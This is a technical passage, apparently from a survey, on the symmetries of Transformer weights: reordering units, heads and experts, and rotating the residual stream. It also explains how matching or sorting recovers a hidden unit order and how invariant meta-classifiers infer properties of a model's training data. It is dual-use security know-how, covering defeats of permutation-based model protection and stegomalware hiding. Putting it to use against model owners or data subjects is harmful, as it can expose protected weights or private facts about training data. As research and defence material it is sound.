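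Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. The mask is a matrix M that has −∞ wherever the column comes after the row and zeros elsewhere, and the model adds it to the scores. Reordering the tokens changes the masked scores from S + M to PSPᵀ + M, where S is the original score matrix. Equivariance requires P(S + M)Pᵀ instead, so PMPᵀ must equal M, which is true only for the identity permutation. The mask therefore breaks the symmetry even in a model without position vectors. Someone who controls the software can restore the symmetry by using PMPᵀ as the mask.

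Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of position vectors. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) describes it, RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For the token at position i, it rotates pair f by the angle iθ_f, where θ_f = b^(−2f/k) and b is typically 10,000. The score of two tokens then depends on their vectors and on the distance between their positions. Reordering tokens changes these distances, so attention with RoPE is equivariant only if each token keeps its old position number.

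### Hidden units of the MLP

The other symmetries of a Transformer are parameter symmetries. A plain MLP with one hidden layer computes φ(XW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Because the activation φ is elementwise, replacing W₁, b₁ and W₂ with W₁P, b₁P and PᵀW₂ gives the same function for any permutation matrix P.

Most recent language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two sets of hidden values entry by entry:

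MLP(X) = (σ(XW_gate) ⊙ XW_up)W_down

As with the gates of an LSTM, the entrywise product requires both factors to be in the same order. A matched reordering therefore replaces W_gate with W_gateP, W_up with W_upP and W_down with PᵀW_down. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) add that the values in XW_up can be rescaled by replacing W_up with W_upS and W_down with S⁻¹W_down, for any diagonal matrix S with no zeros on its diagonal. This works with any activation function because XW_up does not pass through it, and the scaling factors can be negative.

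No weight matrix directly connects the hidden units of one MLP to those of another, so each layer can have its own permutation. OLMo-7B, an open language model, has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP hidden units each, and the units in each layer can be ordered in about 10³⁹⁷¹³ ways.

### Attention heads and their groups

Because attention adds up the outputs of its heads, the order of the heads does not matter as long as each head's four matrices stay together. Model files usually store the heads side by side in large matrices, so reordering the heads means moving whole blocks of columns in W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the corresponding blocks of rows in W_O.

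*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) points out that a head can also be split in two. Both halves keep the attention weights A, and they divide the output in the proportions α and 1 − α. Duplicate units in a feedforward network can divide their output in the same way. In a model with a fixed number of heads, this matters only if two heads attend identically or one head is idle.

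Many models save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Suppose a layer has 32 query heads in 8 groups of 4. The groups can change places if each keeps its key and value heads, and the four query heads within a group can also change places. But a query head cannot move to another group, because it would be matched with the wrong keys. This leaves 8! × (4!)⁸ orders, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, compared with 32!, or about 3 × 10³⁵, if every query head had its own keys and values.

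### Coordinates inside a head

The attention weights A average over tokens and do not mix the coordinates of the value vectors, so A(VP) = (AV)P for any permutation matrix P. Replacing W_V with W_V P and W_O with PᵀW_O therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. Queries and keys affect the output only through QKᵀ, and (QP)(KP)ᵀ = QPPᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ, so in a model without RoPE, replacing W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K P leaves the attention scores unchanged. If several query heads share a key-value head, they must all use the same permutation as the key head.

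RoPE prevents the coordinates of queries and keys from being reordered freely. In a head with a single pair of coordinates, for example, RoPE could turn the pair by 90° per position, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a) at position 1. A query (1, 2) at position 0 and a key (3, 0) at position 1 then have the score (1, 2) · (0, 3) = 6. Swapping the coordinates gives the query (2, 1) and the key (0, 3). RoPE turns this key to (−3, 0), and the score becomes −6. Without the rotation, the score would be 3 before and after the swap.

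Swapping the two coordinates of a pair has the same effect as reversing the direction of its rotation. Exchanging two pairs gives each the other's rotation speed. Every permutation except the identity does at least one of these or breaks up a pair, so the order of the query and key coordinates is fixed. Value coordinates can still be reordered because RoPE does not rotate them. Some models set some of the frequencies θ_f to zero, and the coordinates that do not rotate can also be reordered among themselves. Someone could also reorder the pairs together with their frequencies, but the software normally sets the frequencies, so the resulting weight file would not work in a standard program.

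### Experts and the router

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W_R with one column per expert, adds a bias in some models, and picks the experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

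The experts can take any order if the columns of W_R and the entries of the router's bias are reordered to match. Otherwise, the router would send tokens to the wrong experts. The hidden units within each expert can also be permuted independently of the other experts. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* reorders experts and key-value heads because permuting the MLPs or the residual stream doesn't move the biases of the router or of the queries, keys and values. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have both sets of biases.

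### The residual stream

The d coordinates of the residual stream can be reordered too, but only with one permutation for the whole model. As in a ResNet, the additions tie all the layers together, which *GradMetaNet* (2025) calls symmetry tying. To replace X by XP everywhere, make these changes:

- the token embeddings W_E, and the position vectors if there are any, become W_EP and TP
- every matrix that reads the residual stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up and the router) is multiplied by Pᵀ on the left
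- every matrix that writes to it (W_O and W_down) is multiplied by P on the right, and so are any biases added with them
- the weights γ of every normalisation step become γP
- the output matrix W_U, which turns the final vectors into scores for the next token, becomes PᵀW_U

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight in γ. The root mean square does not depend on the order of the entries, so RMSNorm gives the same values in the new order if γ is reordered to match. The same holds for the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the equivariance for a single layer with LayerNorm by following the reordered vectors through both additions. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware* proves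 that these changes reorder every weight matrix in the complete model without changing the function it computes.

RoPE doesn't interfere with permuting the residual stream, because it acts on the coordinates inside the heads. The common practice of reusing the token embeddings as the output matrix, W_U = W_Eᵀ, doesn't interfere either, because the permuted output matrix PᵀW_Eᵀ is still the transpose of the permuted embedding matrix W_E P.

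In OLMo-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and so about 10¹³⁰²⁰ possible orders. That is far fewer than a single MLP has.

### Training a reordered model

Xu and colleagues proved that these properties extend to training. They considered a Transformer that receives token vectors Z from an embedding layer and passes its output to a final layer for the task. A row permutation R reorders the tokens, and a column permutation P reorders the coordinates within every token's vector. Whoever runs the model undoes the reordering before the final layer. Xu and colleagues prove four statements, where T is the Transformer and T′ the same Transformer with permuted weights:

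| | Forward pass | Gradients of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (tokens) | T(RZ) = R T(Z) | unchanged |
| Columns (coordinates) | T′(ZP) = T(Z)P | permuted like the weights |

For the column theorem, most weight matrices W become P⁻¹WP, while the MLP's matrices need P on one side only.

A single linear layer Y = ZW shows why the gradients behave this way. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the gradient with respect to W is ZᵀG. After both reorderings, Z becomes RZP and G becomes RGP, so the gradient of the weights becomes

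PᵀZᵀRᵀRGP = Pᵀ(ZᵀG)P

The token permutation cancels because RᵀR = I, and the coordinate permutation rearranges the gradient the same way it rearranged W. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so if the two models' weights are related by P before a step, they still are afterwards. So if we permute the initial weights by P and train on the same data in the same order, the trained weights are permuted in the same way. With the row permutation, the trained weights are identical to those from ordinary training.

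The same argument applies to every permutation described above. If L(gθ) = L(θ) for a loss L, weights θ and a permutation g, then the gradient at gθ is g times the gradient at θ. Adam, the most common optimiser for Transformers, adjusts each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. It applies the same rule to every weight, so permuting the weights permutes Adam's steps in the same way.

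Xu and colleagues tested the forward theorems on trained models. An image classifier's accuracy was 97.65% whether they reordered rows, columns or nothing. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, stayed at 48.55 under column reordering. When they gave the permuted GPT-2 ordinary inputs, perplexity rose to about 10⁷, as bad as with random weights. They proposed using P as a key that authorises people to use a model, and R to disguise data sent to a server.

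The training results were close but not identical. After fine-tuning, the image classifier scored 97.94% with column permutation and 97.75% without it, BERT 93.72% and 94.00%, and GPT-2 93.66% and 94.03%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gaps to randomness in training. The theorem predicts exact agreement only if every random choice in one run corresponds to that in the other and the computer does not round.

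The formula P⁻¹WP applies one permutation both to the residual stream and to the coordinates inside the heads, so P must keep each head's coordinates together. For a model with 768 coordinates and 12 heads of 64, Xu and colleagues count 12! × 64! permitted orders, about 6 × 10⁹⁷, instead of 768!, about 10¹⁸⁸⁴. (Their count gives all heads the same internal order; letting each have its own would allow more.) The architecture does not impose this restriction. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware* multiplies W_Q, W_K and W_V by Pᵀ on the left only, which leaves the heads' coordinates in place and allows all 768! orders. This method also works with RoPE, whereas P⁻¹WP generally does not, because P⁻¹WP reorders queries and keys.

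### Invertible matrices in attention

Permutations are only a small part of the symmetries of attention. Between queries and keys there is no activation function, so any invertible matrix M can take the place of P:

(XW_QM)(XW_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_QMM⁻¹W_KᵀXᵀ = QKᵀ

For example, one can double all the queries and halve all the keys without changing the head's output. Similarly, one can replace W_V with W_VN and W_O with N⁻¹W_O for any invertible matrix N. A head's output therefore depends on these weights only through the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. Theus and colleagues use these products to compare heads because the individual matrices are largely arbitrary.

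Zhao and colleagues describe the symmetries of a full attention layer as permutations of the heads combined with these two invertible matrices for each head. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) stresses that the head permutations are discrete, while the invertible matrices form continuous families, as rescaling does in a ReLU network. The weights of a head with 64 coordinates can change in 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions without changing the function. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 1.2 million such directions.

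Training preserves the continuous symmetries less reliably than it preserves permutations. Doubling the queries and halving the keys halves the gradient for W_Q, so gradient descent soon takes the rescaled model to a different function. Rotations commute with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, because Adam scales each coordinate's step separately.

With RoPE, M must commute with every rotation that RoPE applies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive that M can then only rotate and rescale each coordinate pair separately. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that attention with RoPE has no symmetries other than these, head permutations, and the invertible matrices between values and outputs. The allowed rotations include a quarter turn, which swaps the coordinates of a pair and reverses one sign. In the earlier example,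 it turns the query (1, 2) into (−2, 1) and the key (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score is still 6. Someone can therefore still move query and key weights to new places in the file, although no pure reordering is possible.

Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further, since all the heads in a group must use the same M. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts G × k free parameters between queries and keys for a layer with G groups and RoPE, compared with H × k² for H separate heads without RoPE. With 32 heads, 8 groups and 128 coordinates per head, that is 1,024 instead of 524,288. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision, does not use the rotations left between queries and keys, because there are too few to help. It uses the larger freedom between values and outputs, where each key-value head has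 one rotation.

These symmetries matter to anyone who identifies a model by its weights, since a thief can use them as easily as a permutation. *SELF* therefore takes its singular values from the product W_QW_Kᵀ, in which M cancels. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that, without RoPE, the angle between two query vectors is not a property of the model's function, because the choice of M can change it arbitrarily. RoPE restricts that choice, but they reach the same conclusion for models that use it.

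### Rotations of the residual stream

Only normalisation steps lie between the residual stream and the matrices that read it. RMSNorm without its learned weights commutes with any orthogonal matrix G, meaning a rotation or reflection, because G does not change a vector's length. *ARO* (2026) states that the network's function therefore stays the same if all the matrices that read or write the residual stream are rotated together. G replaces P in the formulas for reordering the residual stream.

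RMSNorm's learned weights γ can be reordered along with their coordinates, but in general they do not allow rotation. Without weights, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating the input by a quarter turn gives (−4, 3), which becomes (−1.13, 0.85), the same result rotated. With the weights (2, 1), the results are (1.70, 1.13) and (−2.26, 0.85), which are not related by a quarter turn. To allow rotation, one first has to merge γ into the next matrix, replacing W by Diag(γ)W. If the model shares one matrix between its token embeddings and its output, it generally has to store two separate matrices after the merge.

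LayerNorm needs one more step, which is to convert it to RMSNorm. Li and Shen show that LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm if every matrix that writes to the residual stream removes the mean from its output in advance. They also rescale the whole stream by one positive factor, which RMSNorm cancels. In practice the cancellation is not quite exact, because RMSNorm adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

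The hidden units of an MLP cannot be rotated because the activation is elementwise. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses permutations for these units and rotations for attention.

### Aligning independently trained Transformers

Experiments on averaging models show how much the rotations matter. Researchers train two models from different random starts, average their weights in varying proportions, and measure how far the loss rises above the originals' loss. The largest rise is called the loss barrier, and models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. Theus and colleagues optimised symmetry transformations of one model to lower the barrier. They either restricted the residual stream to permutations or allowed rotations. All their models had six layers.

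| Model and data | No alignment | Permutations only | Rotations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Permutations removed most of the barrier in these small models, and rotations removed much or all of the rest. Li and Shen extended the method to larger models by transforming both models and including the invertible matrices inside heads. For two versions of Pythia-6.9B, one trained on a deduplicated copy of the other's data, the barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For two versions of OLMo-7B, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53, so size alone does not determine how much of the barrier remains. Leaving out the matrices inside heads raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48 for an image model and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Pythia-160M.

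The low barriers for language models overstate how well the models fit together. Li and Shen tuned the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test set. A 9:1 mixture of two Pythia-6.9B models had a perplexity of 9.7, while the originals had about 13. A symmetry cannot improve a model, so the tuning probably also adapted the mixtures to WikiText. A mixture of two Pythia-1B models answered 64% of science questions from the SciQ benchmark correctly, compared with 84% for an original.

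Two Transformers with different training histories therefore differ by more than the order of their units, so no permutation makes them match fully. A reordered copy of a model is a much simpler case, because it differs from the original only by a permutation.

### Transformations and the weights they affect

In the table, P is a permutation matrix, M and N are invertible, S is diagonal with nonzero diagonal entries, and G is orthogonal.

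| Component | Allowed transformation | What must change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Any order | The order of the outputs; also the mask and position numbers, if the model uses them |
| MLP hidden units | One P per layer, or per expert | Plain: W₁P, b₁P, PᵀW₂. Gated: W_gateP, W_upP, PᵀW_down |
| Ungated values in a gated MLP | Rescaling by S | W_upS, S⁻¹W_down |
| Attention heads | Any order | The head's blocks in W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O |
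| Grouped heads | Any order of groups, and of query heads within a group | Key-value heads move with their groups; blocks of W_O move with their query heads |
| Value coordinates | P or any N, one per value head | W_VN, and N⁻¹W_O for every head that shares the values |
| Query and key coordinates without RoPE | P or any M, one per key head | W_QM for every head that shares the keys, and W_KM⁻ᵀ |
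| Query and key coordinates with RoPE | No reordering; rotation and rescaling of each pair | As above, with M built from those rotations and rescalings |
| Experts | Any order | The columns of W_R and the router's biases |
| Order of the residual stream | One P for the whole model | Embeddings and writing matrices times P; Pᵀ times reading matrices and W_U; γP |
| Rotation of the residual stream | One G for the whole model | As for P, after merging γ into the next matrix and, for LayerNorm, removing the mean |

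## How a lost order is recovered or made irrelevant

Someone who receives a reordered model without the permutation can deal with the unknown order in three ways. If they have a similar model whose order they know, they can match the two models' units. Without such a model, they can sort the units by a fixed rule that puts every reordered copy in the same order. Or they can leave the order unknown and compute only quantities that do not depend on it.

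### Matching as an assignment problem

Neuron matching needs a reference model whose weights resemble those of the reordered model. For each unit i in a reordered layer and each unit j in the same layer of the reference, it computes a score Cᵢⱼ that measures how much their weights differ. It then solves the assignment problem, which is to pair each reordered unit with its own reference unit so that the sum of the pairs' scores is as small as possible.

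Suppose the reference units have the incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Someone changes these weights slightly and shuffles the units, which gives a = (0.9, 1.1), b = (1.1, 0.1) and c = (0, 0.9). With the squared distance as the cost, the cost matrix is:

| | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.9, 1.1) | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| b = (1.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.82 |
| c = (0, 0.9) | 1.81 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

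The best pairing matches a with (1, 1), b with (1, 0) and c with (0, 1), with a total mismatch of 0.05. The next best of the six pairings has a total mismatch of 1.85.

Matching each unit to its nearest reference would have worked here, but it can fail when the changes are larger. If b were (0.9, 0.6) instead, its squared distances to the three references would be 0.37, 0.97 and 0.17, so both a and b would be nearest to (1, 1). The complete pairing with the smallest total would still be the correct one, at 0.40. Pairing b with (1, 1) would leave a with a poor match and raise the total to at least 1.40.

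The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the cheapest pairing without trying them all. If we subtract a constant from a whole row or column, every complete pairing becomes cheaper by the same amount, so the cheapest one remains the cheapest. The algorithm subtracts the smallest entry of each row, then the smallest remaining entry of each column:

```
       costs                  after rows             after columns
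a   1.22  0.82  0.02      1.20  0.80  0.00       1.00  0.80  0.00
b   0.37  0.97  0.17      0.20  0.80  0.00       0.00  0.80  0.00
c   1.81  0.01  1.01      1.80  0.00  1.00       1.60  0.00  1.00
```

The zeros now form a complete pairing of a with the third reference, b with the first and c with the second. No entry is negative, so no pairing can have a lower total. In larger problems the zeros may not contain a complete pairing yet, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

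Standard versions of the algorithm need roughly n³ steps for n units. For 1,000 units that is a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds, even though there are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. For the 11,008 hidden units of one MLP in OLMo-7B, the algorithm needs about 10¹² steps, and there are about 10³⁹⁷¹³ possible orders. The number of orders offers no protection against someone with a good reference, because each unit's weights are evidence of where it belongs.

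### A condition for exact recovery

Guo and colleagues give a condition under which matching is certain to recover the right order. Let W be the reference matrix, τ the change that fine-tuning made to it, and P(W + τ) the reordered result. Write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. The margin δ is the distance from the reference to its nearest reordered copy:

δ = the smallest ‖SW − W‖ over all permutation matrices S except the identity

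By the theorem, matching undoes the reordering exactly if ‖τ‖ < δ/2, because T = Pᵀ is then the only permutation matrix that minimises ‖TP(W + τ) − W‖.

To prove it, let S = TP, which is also a permutation matrix. For the correct choice T = Pᵀ, S is the identity and the distance is ‖τ‖. For any other T, the distance is

‖(SW − W) + Sτ‖ ≥ ‖SW − W‖ − ‖Sτ‖ ≥ δ − ‖τ‖ > ‖τ‖

The first step uses the triangle inequality. The second uses the definition of δ and the fact that reordering the rows of τ does not change its norm. The last uses the assumption ‖τ‖ < δ/2. Every wrong order is therefore further from the reference than the right one.

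The distance d between the two closest rows determines δ, so there is no need to search through n! copies. Any reordering that changes the matrix moves at least two rows, each by at least d, and swapping the two closest rows achieves this minimum, so δ = √2 · d. In the example, d is 1 and δ/2 is about 0.71. The larger of the two perturbations had norm √0.40, or about 0.63, which is below δ/2, so the theorem guaranteed recovery even though b was nearest to the wrong reference.

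The condition is strict for wide layers, because ‖τ‖ combines the changes to all the units, while d depends on only two of them. In a layer of 3,000 units whose weights all move equally far, each unit may move by at most about 1/77 of d. Matching is also exact, however wide the layer is, if every unit moves by less than d/2, because each unit then remains closest to its own reference. Neither condition helps if two units have the same incoming weights, since d is then zero. Their outgoing weights may still distinguish them, unless the units are exact duplicates.

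Guo and colleagues successfully attacked protected models, which is evidence that real fine-tuned models meet their condition. They also argue that these models meet it easily, because fine-tuning changes the weights by two to three orders of magnitude less than the size of the weights. That ratio is weaker evidence and does not prove that the condition holds, because δ depends on the two closest rows, not on the size of the whole matrix.

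The proof also assumes a squared-distance cost, whereas the attack uses negative cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two weight vectors. The two costs are equivalent if every row has length one, so the theorem holds for cosine similarity when W and τ refer to rows rescaled to that length. It does not hold for the original rows. For example, if the reference has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), the margin is √2 and the theorem guarantees recovery from an unmodified copy, but the cosine similarity is 1 for all four pairs and cannot distinguish the units. Ignoring length helps when someone has both rescaled and reordered the units of a ReLU network, because a positive rescaling does not change the direction of a unit's incoming weights.

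### Matching after fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning

De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested how much the weights of nine vision models can change before matching fails. The models classified images, segmented them, detected objects or compressed video. The researchers shuffled the second-to-last layer of each model and modified the weights, then matched each original unit to the unit in the altered model with the highest cosine similarity. This is simpler than solving the assignment problem, but two original units can be matched to the same altered one.

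After fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original number of epochs (passes through the training data), the method still returned every unit to its place in all nine models. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, did little to impede recovery until the models themselves had stopped working. At four bits, the method still restored every unit in seven of the models, although four of those seven misclassified about 97% of images or more.

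The more extreme tests show when matching fails. In the table, noise of 7 means random numbers whose standard deviation is seven times that of the layer's weights, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The error is the classifiers' share of misclassified images, and a comparable measure for the other two models.

| Model | Change | Units restored | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
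| ViT-B/32, classifier | 2 bits | 100% | 24.1 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-50, classifier | 2 bits | 31.5% | 23.9 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16, classifier | Noise of 7 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 41.3 |
| DeepLab-v3, segmentation | Noise of 7 | 41.0% | 32.3 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-101, classifier | 99% pruned | 78.8% | 22.6 | 26.0 |
| YOLO-v5n, object detector | 91% pruned | 65.9% | 48.7 | 50.0 |

In the last three rows, the method lost track of many units while the model still worked almost as well as before. For pruning, De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute this to skip connections, which carry information around the damaged layer. When they pruned the whole model instead of one layer, these models behaved much like the others. A model owner or thief who can severely damage a single layer without ruining the model can therefore make that layer's order hard to recover, but the damage leaves little of its original content to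 put in order.

A rough calculation shows why matching otherwise tolerates so much noise. Suppose each unit has 2,000 independent incoming weights with mean zero. The cosine similarity of two unrelated units is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2000, or 0.02. Noise as large as the weights lowers a unit's similarity to its own original from 1 to about 0.71. Noise seven times as large lowers it to about 0.14, still more than six standard deviations above zero. A unit with only 50 incoming weights would be much harder to identify at that noise level, because the standard deviation for unrelated units would also be about 0.14.

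Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of weight vectors, so it can miss serious damage. De Sousa Trias and colleagues multiplied weights by a constant, and the altered model no longer detected a pedestrian even though every similarity was still 1. A check that uses matching to confirm a model is intact should therefore compare lengths too.

Researchers have also tried to identify units by their responses to specially learned inputs, so that the owner would not have to compare weights. When they used a single input to rank all the units by response, 1% of additional training was enough to misplace 90% of them. Using a separate input for each unit still worked after all the modifications, but storing those inputs took more space than the model itself.

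### Networks trained independently

Two networks trained from different random starts differ by more than the order of their units, so matching can only look for the closest fit between them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond similarly. Weight matching needs no data and looks for the permutations that maximise the overlap between the two sets of weights.

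Weight matching in a deep network is more than a series of separate assignment problems. To compare the incoming weights of two units, we need to know which units in the layers below correspond, and to compare their outgoing weights we need the same information about the layers above. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) handles this by improving one layer at a time. Let Aₗ and Bₗ be the weight matrices of the two networks, and let Pₗ be the current permutation of layer l in network B. The method computes

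Aₗ Pₗ₋₁ Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Bₗ₊₁

Entry (i, j) of this matrix measures how well the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i in A agree with those of unit j in B, given the current orders of the neighbouring layers. Solving an assignment problem with these scores gives a new Pₗ. The method starts with every Pₗ equal to the identity, goes through the hidden layers in random order, and repeats until nothing improves.

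The procedure must stop, because no step lowers the total overlap and the number of orders is finite. But it may stop at an arrangement that only reordering several layers at once could improve, so *Git Re-Basin* claims only an approximate maximum. It reports that weight matching was surprisingly competitive with methods that use data, and much faster.

Someone who has the original feedforward network can recover the neuron order of a reordered copy one layer at a time. The inputs are in a known order, so they can match the neurons in the first hidden layer by solving an assignment problem, rearrange the columns of the next weight matrix to match, and repeat the process for each later hidden layer.

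Researchers match independently trained networks in the hope that they have learned much the same units in different orders. Theus and colleagues found that permutations remove much of the loss barrier between small Transformers, but not all of it. Chijiwa tested whether one permutation could make the successive weight changes of two networks agree during training. For networks with one hidden layer, Chijiwa proved that a suitable permutation makes the expected gradients at the start of training agree more closely as the layer gets wider. In modern architectures, the agreement was weak or disappeared after a few hundred training steps. The agreement depended mainly on the architecture and on whether the networks started from random or pre-trained weights, and hardly on the dataset.

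Even so, approximate matches can be useful. Chijiwa permuted the weight changes from one training run and applied them to a network with different initial weights. The resulting network had some accuracy before any training of its own, and it then learned faster than a network trained from scratch.

An independently trained network does not help an attacker recover a secret order of units, even if it matches the protected model well. Its units' order arose from different random starting weights, so the match does not reveal the protected model's original order. The attacker needs a reference network that shares an ancestor with the protected model, or at least its random starting weights. If the attacker only wants to average the protected model with one of their own, the original order is irrelevant and an approximate match may be enough.

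### Sorting into a canonical order

Units can be sorted without a reference by giving each one a score that depends only on its own weights, such as the sum of its incoming weights. A reordered copy has the same units and scores, so sorting puts it in the same canonical order. In a deep network, the first hidden layer is sorted and the columns of the next weight matrix are rearranged to match before the next layer is sorted.

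Ordering two units with equal scores requires a further rule. The reference units (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the sums 1, 1 and 2, so the first two are tied. Ordering tied units by their first weight breaks the tie and works for exact copies.

However, small changes to the weights can reverse the order of units whose sums were tied or nearly tied. In the slightly changed copy at the start of this section, the unit that came from (1, 0) has a sum of 1.2 and the unit that came from (0, 1) has a sum of 0.9. Other changes of the same size could have produced (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 1.1) instead, with sums of 0.9 and 1.2, and sorting would then have reversed their order.

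A wide layer almost certainly contains units with nearly equal scores. If the scores of 500 units fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbouring scores is 0.002, but the smallest gap is typically about 0.000004. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found that the smallest gap between the units' norms in a layer of VGG-16 was around 10⁻⁵. Quantisation scrambled the ranking before it reduced the model's accuracy. A large change in one unit's score also moves every unit between its old and new ranks by one place. Matching is more robust because it compares all of a unit's weights instead of one number.

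No sorting rule can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both vectors gradually rotate by half a turn. Each ends where the other began, so the layer contains the same pair of units as at the start. A rule that never switched the units during the rotation would end with the two weight vectors in the opposite order, but a canonical rule must always give the same pair the same order. Every such rule must therefore switch the units at some point in the rotation, and near that point a tiny change in the weights is enough to trigger the switch.

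ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. An adversary can rescale each unit to any norm without changing the network's function, and so can choose the order that sorting by norm produces. Rescaling all the units to the same norm before sorting would prevent this, but the norms would then no longer determine an order.

Matching can provide a canonical order if every network is matched to the same reference. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) trains a model to generate the weights of neural networks. It first uses *Git Re-Basin* to match each network in its training set to a common reference, so that the generator does not have to learn many reordered versions of similar networks. Two reordered copies of the same network may not come out identical, because the search can stop at different local optima, but a roughly consistent order is enough for the generator.

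### Classifiers that work in any order

Some quantities computed from the weights do not depend on the order of the hidden units. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has W₁ with rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and W₂ = (3, −1). The product W₂W₁ is (4, 5). Swapping the hidden units with a permutation matrix P leaves this product unchanged, because (W₂Pᵀ)(PW₁) = W₂W₁. A classifier that receives only such quantities gives the same answer for every reordered copy of a network.

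Researchers have used such classifiers for property inference attacks, which try to discover a fact about a model's training data as a whole. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, give the example of a model that recognises smiles and was trained on 50,000 photographs. An attacker who has the model's weights wants to know whether 70% of the people in the photographs were men, or half. The attack has four steps:

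1. Collect two datasets, one with each proportion of men.
2. Train many "shadow models" on each dataset, with the same architecture as the target model.
3. Train a second network, the meta-classifier, to tell from a shadow model's weights which dataset it was trained on.
4. Give the meta-classifier the weights of the target model.

The order of the units makes the third step difficult. Each shadow model starts from different random weights, so a unit that carries useful information may be in position 5 in one model and position 800 in another. A classifier that takes the weights as one long list has to learn to recognise the same pattern in every position.

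Karan Ganju and colleagues tried two approaches to this problem in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2018). One sorts the units by the sum of their weights, and the other treats each layer as a set. The set version follows Deep Sets, applying a function φ to each unit and a function ρ to the combined results of all the layers. Above the first hidden layer, a unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the units below, so a fully invariant design has to treat those weights as a set too, for instance by attaching to each weight a description of the unit it comes from.

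The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the classifier that ignored the symmetry was right between 55% and 77% of the time in most experiments, where guessing between two equally likely properties would give 50%. Sorting always improved on this, and treating the layers as sets did better still, with accuracies from 85% to 100%. The experiments used census records, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and measurements from computer processors. In a related master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), Ganju also tried representing the network as a graph and again found sets the most effective.

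The inferred property can be unrelated to the model's task. Ganju and colleagues attacked a model that detected cryptocurrency mining from processor measurements. They could tell whether the computers that supplied its training data had been patched against two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. An intruder could use this information to choose an attack on those computers.

A model owner cannot prevent this by shuffling the units before releasing the model, since an invariant classifier gives the same output for the shuffled copy. Ganju and colleagues suggested rescaling the units instead, a symmetry that the set representation does not remove. Stock and colleagues object that this defence works only for ReLU and similar activations. An attacker could also undo much of its effect by rescaling every unit to a standard norm before classifying the model.

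Stock and colleagues tried to remove the information itself with property unlearning, which adjusts a trained model until a particular meta-classifier can no longer detect the property. This worked well against that meta-classifier, with a small loss of accuracy on the model's own task, but it did not protect against others trained for the same purpose. They found that different meta-classifiers relied on weights in different parts of the target model. They conclude that the property leaves traces throughout the weights, so changing the model after training may never remove them all.

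To carry out these attacks, an attacker must train many shadow models, which takes a lot of compute for a large target, and must have data similar to the target's. Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker's data are distributed almost exactly like the target's. Berthold also points out that learning only whether a dataset has more men than women is of limited use, and extends the attack to estimate proportions in up to 20 classes.

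### Weight-space networks

Weight-space networks take the weights of other networks as input. A set classifier gives one answer for a whole model, but tasks such as editing or pruning need an equivariant output with a value for each weight.

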